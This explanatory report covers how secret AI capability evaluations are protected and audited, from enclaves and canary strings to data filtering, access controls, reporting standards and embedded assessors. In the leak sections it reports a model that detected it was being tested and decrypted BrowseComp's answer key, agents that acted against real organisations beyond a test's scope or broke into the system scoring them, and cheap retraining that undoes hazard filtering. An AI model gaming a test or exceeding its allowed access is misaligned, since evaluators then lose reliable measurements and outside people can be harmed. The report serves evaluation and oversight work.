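Whoever produces a zero-knowledge proof has to run the model on the questions, so a developer that produced the proof would see them. The proof would have to be combined with an enclave, or with a method of computing on encrypted data, to make the evaluation double-blind.

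The main obstacle for large models is the amount of computation. A model with 10 billion parameters performs roughly 20 billion additions and multiplications for every token it writes. Answering 156 questions at 500 tokens each would take about 1.6 quadrillion of these operations. The proof has to cover all of them, and producing it takes far more computation than running the model.

Beers and Toner list zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques OpenMined draws on, but both the 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot relied on enclaves. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on how outsiders can verify claims about AI systems, lists both the proofs and protected hardware among the subjects discussed. No published dangerous capability evaluation of a leading model appears to have used a zero-knowledge proof.

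## How sealed material leaks and can end up in training data

An enclave protects the questions only while the test is running. They can also leak before the test, when people write them, try them out and send drafts to reviewers, or afterwards, when people store transcripts and publish examples.

Even a small leak can change a test's result. Suppose five of the 52 protocols behind TroubleshootingBench leaked with their 15 questions and answers, and a model that would have scored 30% learned them all. It would then score about 37%, just above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%. If someone noticed the leak, OpenAI could correct the score by dropping the 15 questions.

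If the material is hazardous, a leak can also teach a model or a reader the dangerous knowledge the evaluator wanted to detect, and nobody can undo that. A developer can leave the text out of its next model's training data, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

The two harms of a leak, spoiling the test and spreading dangerous knowledge, don't always occur together. A leaked list of which files are malicious ruins a malware test without teaching anyone to write malware. A single leaked laboratory answer would change a TroubleshootingBench score by at most 0.6 points, but it might give a particular reader the one piece of information they lacked.

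### Questions typed into a chatbot

Researchers have exposed large numbers of test questions by trying them on chatbots. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu et al., 2024) reviewed papers that tested ChatGPT between its release in November 2022 and early October 2023. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to train on conversations in the consumer web version, but not on content sent through its API. Of the 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the web version, exposing about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets.

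That comes to some 52,000 items per paper, far more than anyone would paste in by hand. Unofficial programs could automate the job, and many of the papers mention using them. The total may be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues usually assumed that the whole dataset was used when a paper gave no sample size. But the total leaves out the trial prompts that researchers seldom report.

The count covers items exposed to OpenAI, and nobody outside the company knows how many of them it trained on. Users could opt out of having their data used for training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no evidence that any of the researchers did. They also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT, after updates, did better on tests it had already been given.

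A question that a researcher enters in a chat may be better training material than the same question on a web page, because the researcher adds instructions for answering it. Some researchers also supplied the correct answers.

These terms date from 2023. Providers can change their terms and set different ones for consumer and business accounts, so an evaluator has to check the current terms for the account used to send the questions. Sealed material may be more likely to leak outside the official run. For example, a clockmaker who wrote one of the fifty tower clock cases might paste a draft into a free chatbot to tidy up the wording. Even a good contract between the evaluator and the developer wouldn't cover the clockmaker's account.

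### Answers left on the web

Answers also leak through papers that print worked examples, code repositories that include the marking program, and transcripts that record a question next to the correct response.

In early 2026, a model obtained the protected answers to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online. *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that the model recognised that it was being evaluated, identified the test, and decrypted the answer key.

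Anthropic corrected its published scores after a better detection method found leaks that the original method had missed. For the model working alone, Anthropic marked three more answers wrong, which lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a version with several agents, the new method flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of those leaks and reran the 11 questions. The agents still got eight right, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

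The model could therefore answer most of these questions without the leaks. Three answers changed the BrowseComp score by only 0.24 points, which implies that the test has about 1,250 questions. On the 60-question Gryphon set, three answers would change the score by five points.

Encrypting a published answer key keeps readable answers out of web crawls, which helps prevent training contamination. It protects much less against an agent with tools, because a capable agent may be able to unlock any file that outside researchers can. Dyno's arrangement is safer in this respect because Dyno keeps the answers and does the grading itself.

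Some answers become public without anyone making a mistake, when the researchers who supplied them publish their results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 experimental results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly.

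### Agents that reach beyond the test

An agent that acts outside its test environment can retrieve answers or expose the test questions. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were targeting the system that scored them. That month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and other systems during security tests. Reuters reported that Anthropic blamed a misconfigured environment at an outside evaluator.

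The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a different problem, found in the same month. AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped, and it found no evidence of real-world harm.

One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. In a sealed test, such messages can leak details of a private task onto a public website and contaminate later runs. An evaluator who searched the web for answers before the test would not have found these messages, because the agent wrote them during the test.

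UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, it announced that it had made three changes and could resume most of its evaluations:

- **Internet access.** The institute tightened its network controls. It had said in August that staff would have to justify giving an agent access, which had been the default in its cyber tests.
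- **Monitoring.** It now watches evaluations as they run. In July, general security monitoring had raised the alarm only after data started leaving a test system.
- **Test design.** It reassessed its evaluations and the environments they run in. A faulty prompt had led some of the July agents to believe that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope, so the institute had promised to check that the intended route works.

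One drawback of these controls is that an agent without internet access may score lower than it would in real use. UK AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it. The faulty prompt doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

### Tests that developers have trained on

Developers have occasionally disclosed that a test went into their training data. Anthropic first said that the only data Claude Opus 4.5 had trained on from ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the reasoning puzzles, was the public training set. In November 2025, it corrected this, saying that it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. Its reported scores came from the semi-private set, which it had not trained on, but the correction shows that even a developer can be wrong at first about what its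 model trained on.

Neither ARC-AGI-1 nor SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI showed that several models had seen the material, is a dangerous capability test. A developer's silence about a virology or hacking set doesn't show whether the set has leaked, because the developer may have searched and found nothing or may never have searched. An owner who finds a leaked copy of a hazardous test also has a good reason not to announce it, since that would send people looking for the copy.

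### Markers, missing solutions and harmless substitutes

A canary string keeps a published test out of training data only if several parties cooperate. The test's creator has to put the string in every file and tell developers about it. Anyone who copies a file has to leave the string in place. Each developer then has to search its training data for the string and delete every document that contains it.

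Copies can easily lose the marker, for example when somebody pastes one question into a chat. Balloccu and colleagues doubted that developers could remove leaked tests from chat records, partly because users shorten and reword the questions. Because the marker is unique, an owner can search for it to find and remove the copies that still have it, but a stranger can run the same search to find and read them.

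The owner of a sealed test can give developers the marker without revealing any questions, so the developers can filter out leaked copies of the owner's files.

Another precaution is to release the tasks without their solutions. Other researchers can still run a hacking challenge if a program can detect success. The protection lasts until somebody solves the challenge and posts the answer, as competitors have done with many capture-the-flag contests. Withholding the solution helps more when the answer is the hazardous part, but a question can also be hazardous if it points readers towards a dangerous idea.

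Evaluators can avoid most of the hazard by testing a harmless substitute. Turner reports, for example, that the research group Sequitur asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of "three benign proxy organisms" in a simulated laboratory. If such a task leaked, later scores would be less reliable, but the public would be in little danger. However, as with Dyno's RNA task, success with a harmless substitute may not carry over to a dangerous case.

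Harmless questions can also be public, which lets outsiders find their faults. WMDP-Bio is a widely used set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but not directly useful for them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

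### Filtering hazardous text out of training data

A developer can also remove hazardous text from its training data, whether or not the text carries a marker. To test how well this works, O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter used a list of suspicious terms that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The strict version of the filter discarded the rest. The milder version did the same for the main training data, but for the final phase of training, a second program read the flagged documents and kept the ones that looked harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed from that phase from 9.36%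 to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models had far less knowledge of the target subject. They did no better than chance on WMDP-Bio questions when judging each answer without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by several methods, and compared filtering with *circuit breaking*, extra training that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful text:

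| Attempt to restore the knowledge | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on ordinary text | Resisted | Soon failed |
| Further training on related biology text | Substantially resisted 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Relevant passage in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Further training and relevant passage | Failed | Failed |

Ten thousand training steps cost little. The researchers' four training attacks together took about 17 hours on two H200 processors. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single full attack would need about ten processor-hours, or $50, and that undoing the filter would cost under $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, conditions many attackers would not meet.

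The filter's success may also be specific to its target. The term list came from documents compiled for WMDP-Bio, which also supplied the test questions. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can remove knowledge it has already identified, but it is weaker evidence that filtering would remove hazardous knowledge nobody thought to list.

A filter of this kind might catch a leaked question that names a dangerous pathogen, but it would probably miss one about a technician who forgot to switch off the centrifuge brake, because nothing in the wording looks hazardous. The tacit knowledge in TroubleshootingBench consists mostly of details like this.

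A model can also use a leaked answer it never trained on if somebody pastes the answer into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little in that case, since a person who can find the text can read it directly. The model would help more if the person had the text but couldn't understand it.

Filtering makes a low score harder to interpret. The score may be accurate for the model as released, but if the weights are open, someone can put the missing knowledge back. An evaluator of an open-weight model would therefore have to try to do this before treating a low score as reassuring.

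Developers of protein and DNA models also commonly filter their training data. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify releasing a model's weights, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026).

To test this justification, Maiwald and colleagues trained versions of the protein language model ESM-2 with and without viral proteins. In one task, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements using Spearman's correlation. In the largest model, which had three billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and hardly changed it across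 186 sets on other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family, the retroviruses.

Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models and cost more to reverse in them, so it might protect better in models bigger than those tested. At the sizes tested, the cost would deter almost nobody who had the removed data.

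### Graded access to biological data

An attacker who wants to undo a developer's data filtering needs suitable data to train the model further. If that data is on the web, the filtering does little to stop them. Jassi Pannu, a researcher who has proposed limits on such data, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to it, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it". Pannu also said that developers who exclude viral data have to guess which data matters because they lack expert guidance.

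In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Pannu and other researchers propose restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and giving open access to almost everything else, with regular reviews of which data are restricted. Their scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. A dataset's level depends on how much it could add to a worrying ability in an AI model, and each level adds controls to those below it.

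Restricting data from the day a laboratory produces them would keep the sources of future test questions out of web crawls and leave a record of who had received a copy. Restrictions can't remove copies already in circulation, and evaluators would have to apply for access like everyone else.

The obvious drawback of access controls is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) supports tiered controls in principle but asks how they would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. A new pathogen's genome could be dangerous, but laboratories also need it to start work on tests and vaccines, so a tiered system would need a way to release data very quickly.

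*Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes managed access partly to make data easier to use. The United States produces a lot of biological data, but Judd argues that much of it sits in separate, incompatible collections. A shared system with controlled access could give approved researchers more data than they have now.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining graded access with filtering. A company that keeps its model's weights private could train the model without hazardous text, store that text in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. They found that filtered models can use a passage in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would make this approach work.

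Access controls can apply to software too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would sort AI tools for biology by risk and verify the people who want to use them. But withholding a tool protects little if an AI agent can rebuild it from the published paper. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test it built with SecureBio to measure how well agents can do this. As agents improve, protection will depend more on controlling the data needed to train a rebuilt tool.

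## Reporting results that outsiders cannot rerun

The controls that keep a test secret also stop most people from checking its results. Readers of a system card have to decide how much to trust a score on questions they will never see, and the score often comes from a version of the model that the developer never released.

### Rerunning, repeating and auditing

People can mean three different things when they call a result reproducible. Suppose a second evaluator wants to check a model's score on the fifty tower clock cases:

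| Check | Errors it can reveal | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same cases | A faulty setup or an unlucky run | Impossible without access to the cases |
| Repeat the design with fifty new cases | An unrepresentative or leaked set | Possible if the report explains the design and similar material exists |
| Audit the original run | Wrong marks, or answers the model looked up | Possible for anyone the owner trusts with the records |

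Keeping the test material secret prevents people without access from rerunning the evaluation, but it doesn't completely rule out other checks. A rerun would repeat any mistakes in the answer key because it would use the same key. Outsiders may also be unable to rerun a public test if the developer has withdrawn the model or tested an internal version.

Building a second test with the same design gives a more independent check on the result. For example, GPT-6 Astra's nearly identical scores on the two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test are reassuring if the second version's questions were new. But on a test as small as TroubleshootingBench, chance alone could move the score by several points, which makes two versions harder to compare.

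An audit can find errors that the other checks miss, as CAISI's search of its own logs did. But the public learns only what the auditor is willing and allowed to publish.

### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Outsiders cannot repeat a design that nobody has described. In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups. Under them, a developer should disclose:

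- the threat the test concerns, the scores that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with an answer
- the number and format of the questions, who wrote the marking key, and how the marking worked
- the model version, the safeguards in force, and the methods used to draw out its abilities
- typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
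- who set the human baseline and under what conditions, or why there is none and what comparison replaces it
- the overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so they never all apply to the same test. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise.

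STREAM lets developers redact most of the sample question so that they don't have to publish hazardous material, provided readers can still judge how complex the task is. In their example, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the modification and every laboratory step, but they indicate how long the missing passages are and put the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

A developer can also leave out other sensitive details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides a statement about them. This replaces a public check with a private one, whose value depends on what the independent party did, since reading a description of the test is much less work than checking the marking key.

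OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 meets this standard fairly well in describing TroubleshootingBench. It covers the number of questions, the answer format, the question writers' qualifications and the independent review. Its description of the human baseline is less complete because it omits the conditions under which the 12 experts worked, which STREAM's reporting criteria include.

STREAM counts only what appears in the document being graded, so a later system card that gives a new score without repeating these details would get a lower grade. It also grades only the reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the test it describes is badly flawed.

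### DeepSeek V4 Pro on public and private tests

On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, that showed how hard it is to interpret a private score. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's results, it performed closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

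CAISI described two of the nine benchmarks it used as held-out and uncontaminated. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a successor to the reasoning puzzles described earlier. A limited number of outside organisations may have seen that set. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built and has not released. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line tool, a program that people run by typing instructions, in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden checks that the new version passes.

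Unlike these two, CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, according to CAISI's description in July. CAISI developed it as well, drawing its 285 difficult hacking challenges from an existing training platform developed by Arizona State University. The test most relevant to dangerous capabilities was therefore public, while the private PortBench measures ordinary software engineering.

These are the scores from the May evaluation and from CAISI's July assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2:

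| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 32% (estimate) |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32% |

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated its score on the full set.

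### Why the gap is wider on PortBench

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 34 on PortBench. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference of 27 points. CAISI's July report gives standard errors of 2.8 and 1.8 points for the two models on SWE-bench Verified, and 5.4 and 2.6 on PortBench. Treating the four scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference between the gaps is:

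1.96 × √(2.8² + 1.8² + 5.4² + 2.6²) ≈ 13

The public test, SWE-bench Verified, is certainly contaminated, and DeepSeek V4 Pro may well have seen its solutions. But memorisation can explain DeepSeek's result only if it helped GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.2 by about as much. GPT-5.4 mini trails GPT-5.5 by 8 points on the public test and 37 on the private one. DeepSeek V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by only 1 point on the public test and 3 on the private one, both well within the margin of error, and GLM-5.2 is in almost the same position.

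Every model may have seen the solutions. Memory helps only on tasks a model would otherwise fail, so the weaker models would then gain more and the public gap would shrink. This would be a fault in the test rather than evidence of anything peculiar to DeepSeek.

Tuning could produce a similar pattern. Developers know what SWE-bench tasks look like and can train on thousands of similar repairs, but they have had less opportunity to train for PortBench. Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and only 1 point higher on PortBench, as we would expect if some of the improvement were specific to the familiar format. However, the PortBench scores are imprecise enough that the true gain could be larger.

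Difficulty alone could also widen the gap. Suppose that of every 100 SWE-bench tasks, both models can solve 70 and neither can solve 14, perhaps because the checks are faulty. Only the other 16 can separate the models. If GPT-5.5 solves 11 of those and DeepSeek V4 Pro solves four, the final scores are 81% and 74%. The gap is 7 points on the whole test but 44 points on those 16 tasks. A test with fewer very easy or impossible tasks would show a much wider gap.

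The two tests also measure different skills. Models repair existing projects in SWE-bench but write a complete new version of a program in PortBench, for which CAISI allowed twice the token budget. GPT-5.5 is 6 points behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified but 17 ahead on PortBench. A difference in difficulty could change the size of the gap between two models, but it would not normally reverse their order.

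The results may also depend on the agent program CAISI used to run the models. It was the same simple program for every model, and it may suit some better than others. CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, but that check would not reveal a problem with long programming tasks.

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public test. This lead is larger than the one on PortBench, which is further evidence that a test does not have to be secret to produce a wide gap. Difficulty and differences in skill therefore seem likely to explain much of the pattern, though these scores cannot rule out contamination. To isolate the effect of contamination, an evaluator would need new SWE-bench tasks that are as difficult as the existing ones.

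### What CAISI's advance commitment answers

Nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench, so DeepSeek cannot check its own model's score. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in how American models compare with Chinese ones.

CAISI states that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. If so, it could not have run 20 tests and published the nine on which DeepSeek did worst. But PortBench could still contain mistakes or favour a particular kind of model. The May report does not give a date or a public record of the commitment, so readers have to trust CAISI about that as well.

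One chart in the report could mislead readers because it contrasts the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported with only those from CAISI's set on which DeepSeek's model lags. The full table also includes tests on which the models are close, such as problems from a Princeton mathematics competition, where DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%.

The private tests also affect the headline finding that DeepSeek is eight months behind. CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is:

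p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5 should have about 12 times the odds of solving any given task. The method assumes that this advantage is the same for every kind of task, but the reversal between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 suggests that it varies.

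CAISI gives equal weight to five subject areas, and to each benchmark within an area. If only the nine listed benchmarks counted, PortBench would carry 10% of the weight and ARC-AGI-2 20%, for a total of 30%. CAISI also included older benchmarks, so their combined share is probably somewhat smaller. To find out how much the eight-month estimate depends on the private tests, an outsider would have to refit the model without them, which requires results for each task.

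CAISI's May and July reports give no sample task for PortBench, no human baseline and no number of tasks. The standard error does set a rough limit on the number. For scores between 0% and 100% that average 43.8%, a standard error of 5.4 points is possible only with about 85 tasks or fewer:

0.438 × 0.562 ÷ 0.054² ≈ 84

This assumes CAISI calculated the error from the variation between tasks. In May, CAISI said it planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

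Anyone with enough computing power can check other parts of the evaluation by downloading DeepSeek V4 Pro and running the public tests with the settings CAISI lists. Results for the closed models are harder to check because CAISI's July capability tests used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had some safeguards switched off and that ordinary customers cannot get. CAISI also reached the closed models through cloud services, while it ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled. PortBench could therefore have leaked more easily to the American developers than to DeepSeek, though there is no sign that it did.

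PortBench's tasks appear harmless, so CAISI could publish them when it retires the test. An evaluator whose tasks are hazardous has to offer readers something other than the tasks themselves.

### Samples, baselines and a second evaluator

When evaluators cannot release a full test, the simplest substitute is to publish a few sample questions. They tend to choose their clearest ones, so STREAM asks developers to state whether their examples are representative.

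A human baseline lets readers interpret a score on questions they cannot see. Without one, they know that DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 44% of PortBench's checks but not whether a professional programmer would pass 30% or 95%. CAISI compares the model with other models, which is enough to rank them but doesn't show how capable any of them is in absolute terms.

A second evaluator with access to the questions can rerun the test. OpenAI and SecureBio both ran the Virology Capabilities Test on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's two scores imply about 60% on the questions Astra answered, and SecureBio got 57.8%. These results are close enough to rule out a large error by either organisation. Their agreement doesn't validate the marking key, because both used the same questions.

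The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, argues that outside assessors also contribute expertise and a different perspective. Evaluators can challenge the developer's view of what to measure by designing a new test, but not by rerunning the developer's own.

SecureBio also checks its own tests for leaks. It withholds some questions from all outside organisations and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. For its other private questions, SecureBio withholds the solutions and gives developers only total scores, so they can't train towards particular tasks.

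### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

STREAM covers what goes into a report, but readers also need to know whether the report's writers were free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard for this, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the Forum.

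SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard. It asks for enough access to the model and reports when it does not get it. It discloses its funding and other potential conflicts of interest, and accepts no payment that depends on the findings. It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis. A developer can ask it to remove confidential business information but cannot use redactions to hide poor results. If SecureBio withholds anything, it states whether the omission affects its conclusions. It has also promised to specify which of its tests are private, shared or public, which its summary of the GPT-5.6 tests does not do.

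Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 is too weak on conflicts of interest. Its checklist question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so an evaluator who has just left the developer, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator in an assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The evaluators appear to have disclosed this themselves, so readers could learn about it, but the checklist answer was still "No".

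AEF-1 also bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but, according to Bak-Coleman, does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so. In 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. In 2026, OpenAI chose Goodfire as an outside assessor. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from serving as OpenAI's assessor. Public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

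### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These "embedded" assessors can see records that no system card includes, so they can audit results that the public cannot rerun.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, would receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive. METR would examine the evidence and publish its own conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

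METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help competing developers.

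METR published a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is better than omitting evidence without saying so. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it, and readers cannot judge for themselves.

In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Under the terms described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), the organisations each have an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

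More than 100 researchers and others had set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September. They asked for full editorial control, protection from retaliation, direct communication with company boards, and the same access as highly privileged employees. They would allow redactions only to protect certain interests, including intellectual property, privacy and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. A time limit makes sense for commercial secrets, which lose value as competitors catch up, but it is harder to apply to hazardous test questions.

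Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo Research designed this approach for the risk that models covertly work against their developers. As with claims about that risk, usually only someone inside the company can thoroughly check a claim that no test question entered a model's training data.

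Critics object that the developer still decides which evaluators get access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that companies set the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them, and that the practice depends on the goodwill of a few firms.

According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access. An embedded assessor may find a mistake that no outsider could detect, but if two assessors disagree about an unpublished test, the public cannot run it to find out who is right.
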